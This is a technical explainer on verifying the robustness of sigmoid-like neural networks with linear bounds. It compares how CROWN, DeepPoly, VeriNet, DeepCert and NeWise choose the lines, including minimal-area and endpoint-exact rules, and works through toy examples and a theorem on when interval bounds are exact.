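# Neuron-wise and network-wise tightness of linear bounds on sigmoid-like activations

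## How a network is verified with one line above and one below each activation

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some region. In the standard case, an attacker may slightly lighten or darken each pixel of an image, and the verifier has to show that no combination of these changes alters the class the network predicts. Testing cannot show this because the region contains far too many images to check one by one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that a 784-pixel picture of a digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ variants even if each pixel may take only two values.

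Exact proofs exist for small networks, but the time needed to find them grows very fast with network size. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) mentions an exact solver that can take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. The paper's own method, CROWN, gives up exactness to handle more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It replaces each neuron's activation function with two straight lines, one that never goes below the curve and one that never goes above it, and then works only with those lines. This makes the problem linear, and linear functions are easy to minimise.

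A straight line does not fit a curve exactly, so the resulting guarantee is weaker than the truth by an amount that depends on the lines chosen. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, infinitely many lines qualify on each side, and the choice among them can determine whether a proof succeeds. Researchers call a good choice "tight", but they have not agreed on what that means. Some judge tightness one neuron at a time, from the curve and its two lines (neuron-wise tightness). Others judge it by the guarantee that all the lines produce together (network-wise tightness), which can lead to a different choice of lines.

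The basic technique is not in dispute. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, won this year's verification contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It combines this propagation of lines with a search that splits hard problems into cases.

### The property to prove

In a feed-forward network, layer k takes the previous layer's outputs hₖ₋₁, computes the weighted sums zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, and applies an activation function σ to each sum, so that hₖ = σ(zₖ). The matrix Wₖ holds the weights and the vector bₖ the biases, both learned in training. The network's input is x = h₀. The last layer applies no activation and returns one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

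The activation functions at issue here are sigmoid-like: increasing and S-shaped, convex (bending upwards) below an inflection point and concave (bending downwards) above it. Three are common:

- sigmoid: σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)
- tanh: σ(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)
- arctan: σ(z) = tan⁻¹(z)

All three have their inflection at z = 0.

Fix an input x₀ and a perturbation size ε. The region to check is the box of all inputs x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, which papers call an ℓ∞ ball. Let c be the class the network predicts for x₀, and let t be any other class. The margin against t is the score of c minus the score of t. The network is robust on the box if the margin against every other class is positive for every x in the box.

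Bounding the margin directly works better than bounding the two scores and subtracting. Singh and colleagues give a small example in which one score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the margin is at least −1, which doesn't prove that the first score is always higher. Their method, DeepPoly, treats the margin as one more neuron at the end of the network and finds that it is at least 1. This bound is tighter because it accounts for a term that the two scores share, which is lost when each score is reduced to a range.

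### Back-substitution and the sign rule

Each neuron needs a pre-activation interval [l, u] that contains every value its activation function can receive while x stays in the box. An upper line is valid if it lies on or above the curve throughout [l, u], and a lower line is valid if it lies on or below the curve throughout [l, u]. The lines don't have to bound the curve outside the interval, so narrower intervals allow closer lines.

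Suppose for the moment that all the intervals and lines are in hand and the verifier wants a lower bound on the margin. It starts at the output, where the margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant. It then replaces each activation with one of its two lines according to a sign rule. An activation with a positive coefficient takes its lower line, since the smallest the term can be is the coefficient times the smallest the activation can be. An activation with a negative coefficient takes its upper line, because multiplying by a negative number flips the inequality. (For an upper bound on the margin the two swap places.)

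This leaves a linear function of the last hidden layer's weighted sums. Each is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the verifier substitutes that expression without any approximation and collects terms. It then applies the sign rule to the new coefficients and repeats both steps until only the input remains. Because the rule uses the signs of the collected coefficients, not those of the original weights, the same neuron may contribute its upper line to one bound and its lower line to another.

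A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1]. Two sigmoid neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is 3σ(z₁) − 2σ(z₂) + 1. Both pre-activation intervals are [−2, 2]. One valid pair of lines on that interval, rounded outwards for safety, is

0.204z + 0.472 ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.204z + 0.528.

The coefficient 3 is positive and takes the lower line; the coefficient −2 takes the upper line:

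margin ≥ 3(0.204z₁ + 0.472) − 2(0.204z₂ + 0.528) + 1 = 0.612z₁ − 0.408z₂ + 1.36.

Putting in z₁ and z₂ turns the right-hand side into 0.204x₁ + 1.020x₂ + 1.36.

A linear function is smallest over a box when each coordinate with a positive coefficient is at the low end of its range and each with a negative coefficient is at the high end, so finding the minimum requires no search. For a·x + d on the box around x₀, the minimum is a·x₀ + d − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). Here both inputs are −1, and the minimum is 1.36 − 1.224 = 0.136. This is the certified output bound, the verifier's guaranteed lower bound on the output. It is positive, so the toy network is robust on the box.

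The true minimum of the margin is about 0.30, so the bound from the lines is a little under half the true value. It is still much better than the bound from the crudest method, which directly inserts each sigmoid's range on [−2, 2], from 0.119 to 0.881, and gives about −0.40. That method allows z₁ to be −2 while z₂ is 2, which is impossible for any input in the box. Back-substitution expresses the bounds on both neurons in terms of the same x₁ and x₂.

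The same procedure also gives the intervals. In the first hidden layer, the weighted sums are linear in the input, so the box gives their exact intervals. For a neuron in a later layer, the verifier treats the weighted sum as the output and runs back-substitution twice, once for l and once for u. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a forward pass over the layers with a backward pass inside each step. For m layers of n neurons, the running time grows as m²n³, which is heavy but polynomial. Poor lines in an early layer widen the intervals in later layers, which makes the lines there poorer too.

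### Why one line per side

Two or three lines on each side would also be valid and would follow the curve more closely, but there could be many more bounds to track. Singh and colleagues point out that if a weighted sum has p activations with positive coefficients, and each has two lower lines, substitution can produce 2ᵖ lower bounds on the sum. The next layer multiplies that number again. With one line per side, each bound remains a single linear function as it is carried backwards.

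Restricting each neuron to two lines also makes the relaxed problem a linear program, which general solvers can handle. According to Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, back-substitution gives the same bound as such a solver under mild conditions, and is much faster. Under those conditions, all the slack in the bound comes from the lines and the intervals over which they are drawn.

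### From a yes-or-no proof to a certified radius

The certified radius is the largest perturbation size ε for which the verifier proves the classification unchanged. It has no simple formula, because the lines depend on the intervals and the intervals depend on ε. CROWN therefore uses binary search. For each ε, it recomputes every interval and line and checks whether the certified margin is positive. It then tries a larger ε if the margin is positive and a smaller one if it is not, until the steps are small enough. For three-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues reported radii of 0.0212 with sigmoid activations and 0.0118 with tanh.

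Several papers call this radius the "certified lower bound". In its original setting, the term refers to a lower bound on the "minimum distortion", which is the smallest perturbation that changes the class. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022; a different Zhang), the source of a tool called NeWise, defines ε itself as the "certified lower bound". The term is easy to confuse with the lower bound on the margin. The radius is a distance in input space, whereas the certified output bound is a value of a score or margin, and back-substitution directly produces only the output bound.

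### A failed proof means "unknown"

If the constant in the toy margin is changed from 1 to 0.8, the certified bound drops to −0.064 and the proof fails. But the true minimum is about 0.10, so there is still no input in the box that changes the class. The certified bound is negative only because the lines approximate the activations instead of matching them exactly.

This kind of verifier is incomplete. It can prove many true robustness claims but not all of them, and it cannot reliably refute a false one. If the bound fails to settle the property, "no conclusions can be drawn", as Kern and colleagues put it. Showing that a network is unsafe requires a separate search for a counterexample, an input in the box that the network misclassifies. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, first searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack. If that finds nothing,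 it tries to prove the property with CROWN and then with a version that optimises the lines. It returns "unknown" if neither bound suffices. Ladner and colleagues list the competition's scores as 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, none for "unknown" and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer.

Most tools compute in floating-point arithmetic, so the properties they report as proved are guaranteed only up to rounding error. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own tool and in existing state-of-the-art verifiers. DeepPoly is an exception because it was designed to account for rounding.

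### Chords and tangents

Which lines are valid depends on the part of the S that the interval covers. The two basic candidates are the chord, which joins the curve's endpoints at l and u, and a tangent, which meets the curve at the tangent point with the same slope.

If u ≤ 0, the activation is convex on [l, u]. A convex curve lies below its chord, so the chord is a valid upper line. The lower line has to be a tangent, and a tangent at any point of [l, u] is valid.

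If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave, so the chord is the lower line and the tangent at any point in the interval can serve as the upper line.

If l < 0 < u, the interval contains the inflection point. On [−2, 2], for example, the sigmoid's chord crosses the curve at 0, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. CROWN's upper line instead passes through the left end of the curve, (l, σ(l)), and is tangent to the concave part at some point d ≥ 0. Its lower line passes through the right end and is tangent to the convex part at some d ≤ 0. For sigmoid and tanh no algebraic formula gives d, so CROWN finds it by binary search. On [−2, 2] the upper line touches the curve at about d = 0.92. The toy example uses this pair of lines.

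LeCates and Wu write that whenever l < 0 < u the chord crosses the curve and cannot be a sound bound. That is too strong. When the interval is lopsided, the tangent point d can fall beyond u, and then the chord itself is a valid upper line; the CROWN paper makes exactly this allowance in its table notes, with the mirror image for lower lines. The NeWise paper of Zhang and colleagues has a convenient test, which compares the chord's slope k with the curve's slopes at the two ends:

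- If σ′(l) < k < σ′(u), the chord is a valid upper line and the lower line must be a tangent.
- If σ′(u) < k < σ′(l), the chord is a valid lower line and the upper line must be a tangent.
- If k exceeds both end slopes, the chord fails on both sides and both lines must be tangents.

For the sigmoid on [−4, 0.5], the chord has slope 0.134, and the curve has slope 0.018 at the left end and 0.235 at the right. The chord is therefore a valid upper line, even though the interval contains the inflection point. On [−2, 2], the chord has slope 0.190 and the curve has slope 0.105 at both ends, so both the upper and lower lines must be tangents.

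Checking a proposed line is easy in every case. Zhong and colleagues, whose system proves robustness without revealing the network's weights, needed a check that takes very little computation, and they show that four points are enough. An upper line with positive slope is valid if and only if it is on or above the curve at l, at u, and at every point inside the interval where the curve has the same slope as the line. An S-shaped curve has at most two such points. The same fact also gives an upper line for any slope m, with its intercept equal to the largest value of σ(z) − mz on [l, u]. This is the smallest intercept that keeps the line on or above the curve, and Kern and colleagues build their method on this construction.

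Many lines are therefore valid. Here are three valid upper lines for the sigmoid on [−2, 2], rounded upwards. The first follows CROWN's rule. The second has a chosen slope of 0.15 and is shifted to lie above the curve. The third follows DeepPoly's rule, which takes the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends and draws the line through the curve's right end.

| | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
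| The sigmoid itself | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 0.204z + 0.528 (CROWN) | 0.120 | 0.528 | 0.936 |
| 0.15z + 0.593 (shifted) | 0.293 | 0.593 | 0.893 |
| 0.105z + 0.671 (DeepPoly) | 0.461 | 0.671 | 0.881 |

CROWN's line is almost exact on the left and loosest on the right, while DeepPoly's is the reverse, and no line in the table is lowest everywhere. Researchers have proposed choosing the line that encloses the least area, one that is exact at an end of the interval, or the one that gives the best certified output bound for the whole network. All of these lines are sound, so soundness alone doesn't determine which one the verifier should use.

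## Lines better at every point, and lines of smallest area

One way of ranking lines is beyond dispute. If two upper lines are valid and one is lower than the other at every point of the pre-activation interval, the lower one is better. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, turn this into a definition. An upper line is tighter than another if it is valid and lies strictly below the other at every point strictly between l and u. A lower line is tighter if it is valid and lies strictly above the other there. A line is undominated if no valid line is tighter than it. (Lyu and colleagues call such a line "tightest", but they add that there may be more than one.)

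The words "strictly between" matter when two lines meet at an endpoint. On [−2, 2], the line of slope 0.25 through the left end of the sigmoid is a valid upper bound, but it lies above CROWN's line of slope 0.204 everywhere except at z = −2, where the two meet, so it is never tighter. The definition of Lyu and colleagues ranks it as worse. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) requires the inequality at the endpoints too, so under its definition the two lines are not comparable. The definition of Lyu and colleagues is more useful here.

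In a network with one hidden layer, replacing a bounding line with one at least as close to the activation curve at every point of the neuron's input interval cannot loosen the certified output bound. This is because each neuron's weighted sum is an exact linear function of the network's input, so it stays within that interval.

In deeper networks, Lyu and colleagues observed cases in which tighter lines gave looser final bounds. They prove that this cannot happen if the verifier uses the same set of lines for every bound it computes, including the bounds that fix the intervals. Without that condition, back-substitution may replace z with a linear expression that takes values outside [l, u], where the order of two crossing lines can reverse. Lowering an upper line without changing its slope always avoids this problem, because parallel lines never cross.

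### The envelope and the slopes worth considering

Comparing lines point by point rarely identifies a single best one. The upper envelope, the smallest concave function on or above the activation, helps explain why. A straight line is concave, so every valid upper line lies on or above the envelope. An undominated line must also touch the envelope, since otherwise we could lower it and it would still be valid.

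The upper envelope has the shape of a string pulled tight over the curve. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], it is a straight line from the left end of the curve to z ≈ 0.917, where it is tangent to the curve. From there it follows the curve to the right end. Its slope is 0.204 along the straight part and then falls steadily to 0.105 at z = 2.

Kern and colleagues prove that only slopes in this range are worth considering. Let H be the upper envelope on [l, u] and a_max its steepest slope. For any upper line steeper than a_max, there is a valid line of slope exactly a_max that is strictly lower everywhere except possibly at l. To see why, let U be an upper line of slope a_max + ε, with ε > 0. For every z > l,

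U(z) ≥ H(l) + (a_max + ε)(z − l) > H(l) + a_max(z − l) ≥ H(z) ≥ σ(z).

The first step holds because U starts on or above the envelope, and the third holds because the envelope's slope never exceeds a_max. The expression in the middle is the better line. A companion lemma covers lines flatter than the envelope's smallest slope, a_min, and there the possible exception is at u.

On [−2, 2] the useful slopes therefore run from 0.105 to 0.204. The sigmoid's own slope reaches 0.25 at z = 0, but an upper line with a slope between 0.204 and 0.25 is always dominated. When Kern and colleagues let their optimiser use every slope the curve takes, it proved fewer properties than when they left such slopes out, for five of the six activation functions they tested.

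### A family of lines that cross

Within the useful range, each slope has exactly one line that touches the envelope, and none of these lines dominates another. If two of them touch the concave part of the curve at points d₁ < d₂, each is exact at its own tangent point and lies above the curve at the other's. The lines therefore cross between d₁ and d₂, and each is better on one side of the crossing.

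The undominated upper lines for the sigmoid on [−2, 2] are thus the tangents at points from about 0.917 to 2. The table gives the two extremes and, between them, the line of slope 0.15 from the earlier comparison. The "excess" columns show how far each line lies above the curve at the ends of the interval.

| Tangent point | Slope | Intercept | Excess at z = −2 | Excess at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
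| 0.917 | 0.204 | 0.527 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 1.491 | 0.150 | 0.593 | 0.173 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.671 | 0.342 | 0 |

(The steep line is the one from the toy example, where its intercept of 0.5273 was rounded up to 0.528.)

The steep line and the endpoint tangent cross at about z = 1.45. The steep line is lower to the left of that point, by as much as 0.342, and the endpoint tangent is lower to the right, by at most 0.055. Neither line is better in the pointwise order, even though the steep line's largest advantage is bigger, because that order provides no way to weigh a loss at one point against a gain at another.

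Lyu and colleagues list the undominated lines for every kind of interval. For upper lines there are three cases:

- If the chord is a valid upper line, it is the envelope, and it is the only undominated upper line.
- If l ≥ 0, the curve is its own envelope, and the tangent at any point of [l, u] is undominated.
- If the interval contains the inflection point and the chord is not a valid upper line, the tangent points run from d* to u, where d* is the tangent point of the line through the left end of the curve.

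Lower lines mirror these cases. On [−2, 2] their tangent points run from −2 to −0.917.

The chord cannot be both an upper and a lower bound unless the curve is straight, so at least one of a neuron's two lines must be chosen from a family of tangent lines. When the chord crosses the curve, both lines must come from such families. A single number, the tangent point, determines each tangent line, but a network with 10,000 sigmoid neurons requires choosing at least 10,000 tangent points.

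### Minimal area means lowest at the midpoint

The commonest way to settle them is by area. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, the paper that introduced the verifier VeriNet, call an upper line r optimal if it minimises

∫ (r(z) − σ(z)) dz, taken from l to u,

among all valid upper lines. For a lower line the integrand is σ(z) − r(z).

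Henriksen and Lomuscio remark that this is a difficult problem because of the non-linear integral and the requirement that the line stay above the curve. The integral turns out to be harmless. The area under σ is the same whichever line one picks, so only the area under the line matters, and for r(z) = mz + b that is

∫ (mz + b) dz = m(u² − l²)/2 + b(u − l) = (u − l) · [m(l + u)/2 + b].

The term in square brackets is the line's height at the midpoint c = (l + u)/2. The area under the line is therefore the width of the interval times this height, so the upper line of minimal area is the valid line that is lowest at c. The lower line with the smallest area between it and the curve is the valid line that is highest at c.

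No valid upper line can pass below the envelope at c, and some valid line touches it there. That line has minimal area. Where it comes from depends on which part of the envelope lies above the midpoint:

- If the chord is valid, the envelope is the chord, and so is the best line.
- If the envelope follows the curve at c, the best line is the tangent at the midpoint.
- If c lies under the straight part of the envelope, the best line is that straight part extended. This is the steepest undominated line, which passes through the left end of the curve and touches it again at d*.

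Henriksen and Lomuscio reach the same three cases by differentiating the area with respect to the tangent point. Their candidate tangent point is (u² − l²)/(2(u − l)), which simplifies to (l + u)/2. If the tangent there is not valid, they use the smallest tangent point that gives a valid one.

On [−2, 2] the midpoint is 0. The tangent there crosses the curve, so it is not valid, and the steep line is the best by area. The area under the sigmoid on this interval is exactly 2, by symmetry, which makes the enclosed areas easy to check:

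- tangent at 0.917: 4 × 0.5273 − 2 = 0.109
- tangent at 1.491: 4 × 0.5926 − 2 = 0.370
- tangent at 2: 4 × 0.6708 − 2 = 0.683

Neither line dominates the other, but the endpoint tangent encloses more than six times as much area as the steep line. All undominated tangent points here lie to the right of the midpoint, and the area grows as the tangent point moves away from it.

Henriksen and Lomuscio find d* with an iteration that starts at u, instead of CROWN's binary search. Each step takes the slope of the straight line from the left end of the curve to the current point, then moves to the point on the concave side where the curve has that slope. On [−2, 2] this gives 2, 1.068, 0.920 and 0.917, so three steps are enough for three decimals. No line from the left end to another point of the curve is steeper than the one to d*, so every step lands at d* or to its right, where the tangent is valid.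 Stopping early therefore still gives a sound bound, but with more area between it and the curve.

The upper and lower lines can be chosen separately under this criterion. The area between them is the width of the interval times the difference of their heights at c, so it is smallest when the upper line is as low as possible at c and the lower line is as high as possible there.

### Where the earlier rules fall

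CROWN, which came two years before VeriNet, uses no single criterion to choose lines for S-shaped functions. On intervals to one side of the inflection point, Zhang and colleagues do not fix the tangent point, so the midpoint is one of many permitted choices. On intervals that cross the inflection point, CROWN's line through the left end is chosen without regard to the midpoint. That line has minimal area on [−2, 2] but may not on other intervals.

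The CROWN paper explicitly minimises area for another activation function, the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. On an interval that contains 0, any lower line az with a between 0 and 1 is undominated. CROWN sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This rule follows from the midpoint identity, because the area is smallest when the line's height at the midpoint, a(l + u)/2, is largest. That happens at a = 1 when the midpoint is positive and at a = 0 when it is negative. An older method, Fast-Lin, always used the slope u/(u − l). On two large ReLU networks, CROWN's certified radii were 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin's.

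*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended this style of verification to convolutional networks. *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) presented RobustVerifier, a tool that handles sigmoid networks by enclosing each activation in linear constraints and passing the result to a linear programming solver. The NeWise paper by Zhang and colleagues describes the relaxations of CROWN, CNN-Cert and RobustVerifier as similar in strategy to VeriNet's but less tight in experiments.

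Wu and Zhang's DeepCert, a 2021 tool built on CNN-Cert, has a more definite rule, described in *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*. It uses the chord on whichever side the chord is valid and the parallel tangent on the other. If the chord is valid on neither side, DeepCert draws each line through one end of the curve, as CROWN does. CROWN, VeriNet and DeepCert therefore all choose the same pair of lines on [−2, 2].

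They part ways on lopsided intervals. For the sigmoid on [−1, 5] the chord is a valid lower line, and the upper line has to be a tangent. Each rule picks a different one:

| Rule for the upper line | Tangent point | Excess at z = −1 | Excess at z = 5 | Enclosed area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the left end (CROWN) | 0.488 | 0 | 0.690 | 1.162 |
| Parallel to the chord (DeepCert) | 1.812 | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.600 |
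| Minimal area (VeriNet) | 2 | 0.297 | 0.202 | 0.591 |

CROWN's line reaches 1.68 at the right end, although the sigmoid never exceeds 1, and it encloses almost twice the area of VeriNet's. According to Wu and Zhang, CNN-Cert makes the same choice as CROWN here. They call the lines of their own tool, DeepCert, the tightest of the three on such intervals. That is true of area, at least among these three tools, but not of every point, because CROWN's upper line is lower than DeepCert's for every z below about 1.19, which is more than a third of the interval.

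DeepCert's line, the tangent parallel to the chord, comes within two percent of the minimal area. It minimises the largest excess over the curve, while the midpoint tangent minimises the average excess. The chord meets the curve at both ends of the interval, so a line parallel to it has the same excess at each end. Any other valid upper line must also lie on or above the curve at the point where the parallel tangent touches it, so if it is lower at one end, it must be higher at the other.

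The difference matters for VeriNet, which carries one linear expression per neuron through the network rather than two separate linear bounds. It builds this expression from the lower lines and adds error terms, each of which is initially the largest vertical gap between a neuron's two lines. Once the lower line is fixed, the upper line affects the result only through that gap. On [−1, 5], with the chord as the lower line, the gap is 0.297 for the minimal-area upper line and 0.251 for DeepCert's parallel one, so the parallel line would be the better choice on this interval in VeriNet's form of propagation. For ReLU, Henriksen and Lomuscio do use parallel lines, even though these don't minimise area.

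Kern and colleagues list both CROWN and DeepPoly among the verifiers that choose lines by minimising area. This is accurate for CROWN's ReLU rule, but not for either verifier's rule for S-shaped functions. CROWN's upper line on [−1, 5] has nearly double the minimal area, and DeepPoly's line on [−2, 2] is the endpoint tangent, which encloses the most area of any undominated line.

### What minimal area takes for granted

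There are strong practical reasons to choose the line of smallest area. The rule uses only l and u, and it takes one formula or a few steps of a short iteration per neuron. It always returns an undominated line, because a line that dominated it would enclose less area. A verifier also has to choose a neuron's lines without information about how they will be used. The same upper line may enter the bounds of every neuron in the next layer and several margins, with different coefficients each time, so a line that is good on average is a sensible default. Kern and colleagues start from lines of small area even though they then optimise their lines for the whole network.

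Minimizing the enclosed area assumes that every z in [l, u] counts equally, because the area divided by the width of the interval is the line's unweighted average excess. If some values of z matter more than others, we can give them weights that add up to 1 and let μ be the weighted mean of z. The weighted average height of the line mz + b is then mμ + b, its height at μ. So the best line under that weighting is the one that touches the envelope at μ, and minimal area is the special case in which μ is the midpoint of the interval.

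Every undominated line is optimal for some weighting of the inputs. On [−2, 2] the steep line is optimal for every μ from −2 up to 0.917, nearly three quarters of the interval, so the weights need not be equal for it to be the best choice. The endpoint tangent is optimal only if all the weight is at z = 2.

Certified bounds depend on how tight the lines are at single points. Back-substitution ends at one corner of the input box, which in the toy example was x₁ = x₂ = −1, where z₁ = −2 and z₂ = 0. The certified bound therefore depended on the first neuron's lower line at −2, where it is 0.055 below the curve, and on the second neuron's upper line at 0, where it is 0.027 above. How well the lines fitted elsewhere did not affect the bound at that corner, though it could decide whether a different corner became the minimum. Such a minimum often falls at an interval's endpoints, and a line that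 is loose there can make a proof fail where a line of larger area would have succeeded, as happens in a small network constructed in the NeWise paper.

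## Lines exact at the interval's endpoints

If a line that is loose at the end of an interval can make a proof fail, one remedy is to insist that it be exact there. The NeWise paper of Zhang and colleagues turns this into a second neuron-wise criterion. An upper line h_U qualifies on [l, u] if

h_U(u) = σ(u), and the area between h_U and σ is the smallest possible under that condition.

A lower line h_L qualifies if h_L(l) = σ(l) and, again, it has the least area among the lines that meet this condition. The paper calls these lines "the neuron-wise tightest", but that phrase would fit any rule applied to one neuron at a time, so "end-exact" is a clearer name.

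The upper line only has to be exact at u, and the lower line at l. The activation is increasing, so its outputs on [l, u] run from σ(l) to σ(u). An increasing upper line that meets the curve at u never exceeds σ(u) on this interval, and an increasing lower line that meets it at l never drops below σ(l). Together, the lines therefore allow exactly the outputs that the activation can produce. The minimal-area lines don't have this property. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], they allow outputs from 0.064 to 0.936, although the true range is 0.119 to 0.881.

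The idea came from comparing two verifiers, VeriNet and DeepCert. Zhang and colleagues tracked the pre-activation intervals each one computed through two sigmoid networks with five hidden layers. VeriNet certified the larger radius on one network and DeepCert on the other, and in both cases the verifier with the larger radius also had mostly narrower intervals. Two networks are weak evidence, and the finding is almost self-evident because the output's own interval is the last in the chain.

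### Deriving the three cases

The midpoint identity from the previous section makes the derivation short. A line of slope m through the right end of the curve has height σ(u) − m(u − l)/2 at the midpoint, so the least area goes to the steepest valid line. Such a line is valid if, for every z from l up to u,

m ≤ (σ(u) − σ(z)) / (u − z).

The right-hand side is the slope of the straight line from (z, σ(z)) to (u, σ(u)). Because the curve is S-shaped, this slope rises, falls, or rises and then falls as z moves from l to u. Its lower limit is therefore the smaller of the chord's slope k, reached at z = l, and the curve's slope σ′(u), approached as z approaches u. The end-exact upper line has this smaller slope. By the mirrored argument, the lower line has the smaller of k and σ′(l).

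| Slopes | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| σ′(l) < k < σ′(u) | chord | tangent at l |
| σ′(u) < k < σ′(l) | tangent at u | chord |
| k above both | tangent at u | tangent at l |

There is no fourth case, because an S-shaped curve is flattest at one of its ends, so k can't be smaller than both end slopes.

Lines exact at the interval's endpoints are undominated, but they can enclose a lot of area. On [−2, 2], the upper line is the endpoint tangent, which encloses more area than any other undominated line. On [−1, 5], the upper line encloses an area of 1.147, nearly twice the minimum.

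DeepPoly's lines pass through the same two endpoints as NeWise's and are sometimes flatter. The two rules give the same lines on [−2, 2]. On [−1, 5], NeWise's lower line is the chord, with slope 0.121, while DeepPoly's has slope 0.007.

### The theorem for non-negative networks

Adding the exact ranges of individual neurons does not always give the exact range of their sum, as the toy example in the first section showed. It does so only if all the neurons reach their extremes at the same input.

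Theorem 2 of the NeWise paper describes networks in which they do. It has two conditions:

- In the first weight matrix, the entries of each column are all positive or all negative.
- All weights in later layers are non-negative.

According to the theorem, the lines exact at the interval's endpoints are network-wise tightest under these conditions, meaning that no other choice of valid lines gives any output a higher certified minimum or a lower certified maximum.

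Each column of the first matrix holds the weights from one input coordinate to all the first-layer neurons. These weights share a sign, so raising the coordinate moves all the neurons' weighted sums in the same direction. The proof starts from the corner of the input box where each coordinate is at the low end of its range if its column is positive and at the high end if its column is negative. Every first-layer sum has its smallest value there. The activation is increasing and the later layers have non-negative weights, so every activation and every later sum, through to the output, is also at its smallest. At the opposite corner, every neuron has its largest value.

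Now take a neuron in the second layer, with weights w_r ≥ 0 and bias b. Its inputs all reach their minima σ(l_r) together, so its own minimum is

w₁σ(l₁) + w₂σ(l₂) + … + b.

Here this expression is the neuron's exact minimum, although in a general network it could be lower than any value the neuron reaches. Because the coefficients are non-negative, the verifier bounds the same neuron from below by replacing each activation with its lower line. A rising lower line has its smallest value at l_r, where it equals σ(l_r), so the certified lower bound is the same expression. The mirrored argument with upper lines gives the exact maximum, so the interval passed to the second layer's activations is exact. The same reasoning applies in each later layer.

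The paper finishes with a proof by contradiction that works backwards through the layers, but a shorter ending is possible. The certified bounds equal the true minimum and maximum of each output, so no sound method can give tighter bounds.

Wu and colleagues point out that verifiers fit their lines to overestimated intervals, so a line that is tight on the given interval may not be tight on the values the neuron actually takes. Lines exact at the endpoints also avoid this problem in the networks of Theorem 2, because they leave no overestimate.

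### Interval arithmetic gives the same ranges

The proof requires only that the lines are exact at the relevant endpoint and do not slope downwards. It does not use the area. DeepPoly's lines meet both conditions, so the theorem also holds for them. It holds as well for the horizontal lines σ(l) and σ(u), which are the loosest lines that meet both conditions.

A verifier that uses horizontal lines is doing interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation. It gives every neuron a range and computes each layer's ranges from only the previous layer's. In a network that meets the conditions of Theorem 2, this method is already exact, so the slopes of the lines contribute nothing to the result. It amounts to running the network twice, once on the input corner where every neuron is lowest and once on the opposite corner.

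The paper's example confirms this. Zhang and colleagues take a small network with two sigmoid neurons and replace its three negative weights with positive ones. Both neurons then compute σ(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ + x₂ in [−2, 2], and the output is 12σ(x₁ + x₂). The paper reports a range of [1.430, 10.570] from the end-exact lines. Interval arithmetic gives the same range by multiplying σ(−2) ≈ 0.1192 and σ(2) ≈ 0.8808 by 12.

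Separate work on when interval bounds are exact agrees. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study networks without activation functions, where both the exact and the interval-based answers have simple formulas. For weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a box of radius ε, the outputs vary by

- |W₂W₁|ε in truth
- |W₂||W₁|ε according to interval arithmetic

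where the bars take the absolute value of every entry. The first formula lets positive and negative products cancel before the absolute value, and the second does not. The two agree for every box if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, the products of weights along all the paths between them have the same sign (zeros aside). The authors note that non-negative matrices clearly satisfy this. So do the matrices of Theorem 2, since every path from a given input has the sign of that input's column.

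The condition of Mao and colleagues is also wider because it allows a hidden neuron to have a negative incoming weight and a negative outgoing one, whose product is positive. This also applies to sigmoid networks. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron and adjusting the biases leaves the network's function unchanged. A network can therefore violate the conditions of Theorem 2 as written and still have exact interval bounds.

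Networks from ordinary training fall far short of this. Mao and colleagues measure the gap by dividing the exact width of a network's output range by the width from interval arithmetic, for very small boxes. In a ReLU network trained on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the ratio was 0.001 at the smaller of two perturbation sizes, so the interval bounds were about a thousand times too wide. Training the same architecture on interval bounds raised the ratio to 0.803 but lowered accuracy from 81.2 to 63.0 percent.

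### Exact scores do not give exact margins

Theorem 2 concerns the range of each output, but robustness depends on the margin between class scores. Subtracting a rival class's score puts negative weights into the last layer even if the network has none. Mao and colleagues prove that a classifier is robust on a box exactly when the optimal bounds on the score differences all have the right sign. Work on interval methods therefore focuses on these differences. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines interval bound propagation by the lower bounds it gives on them.

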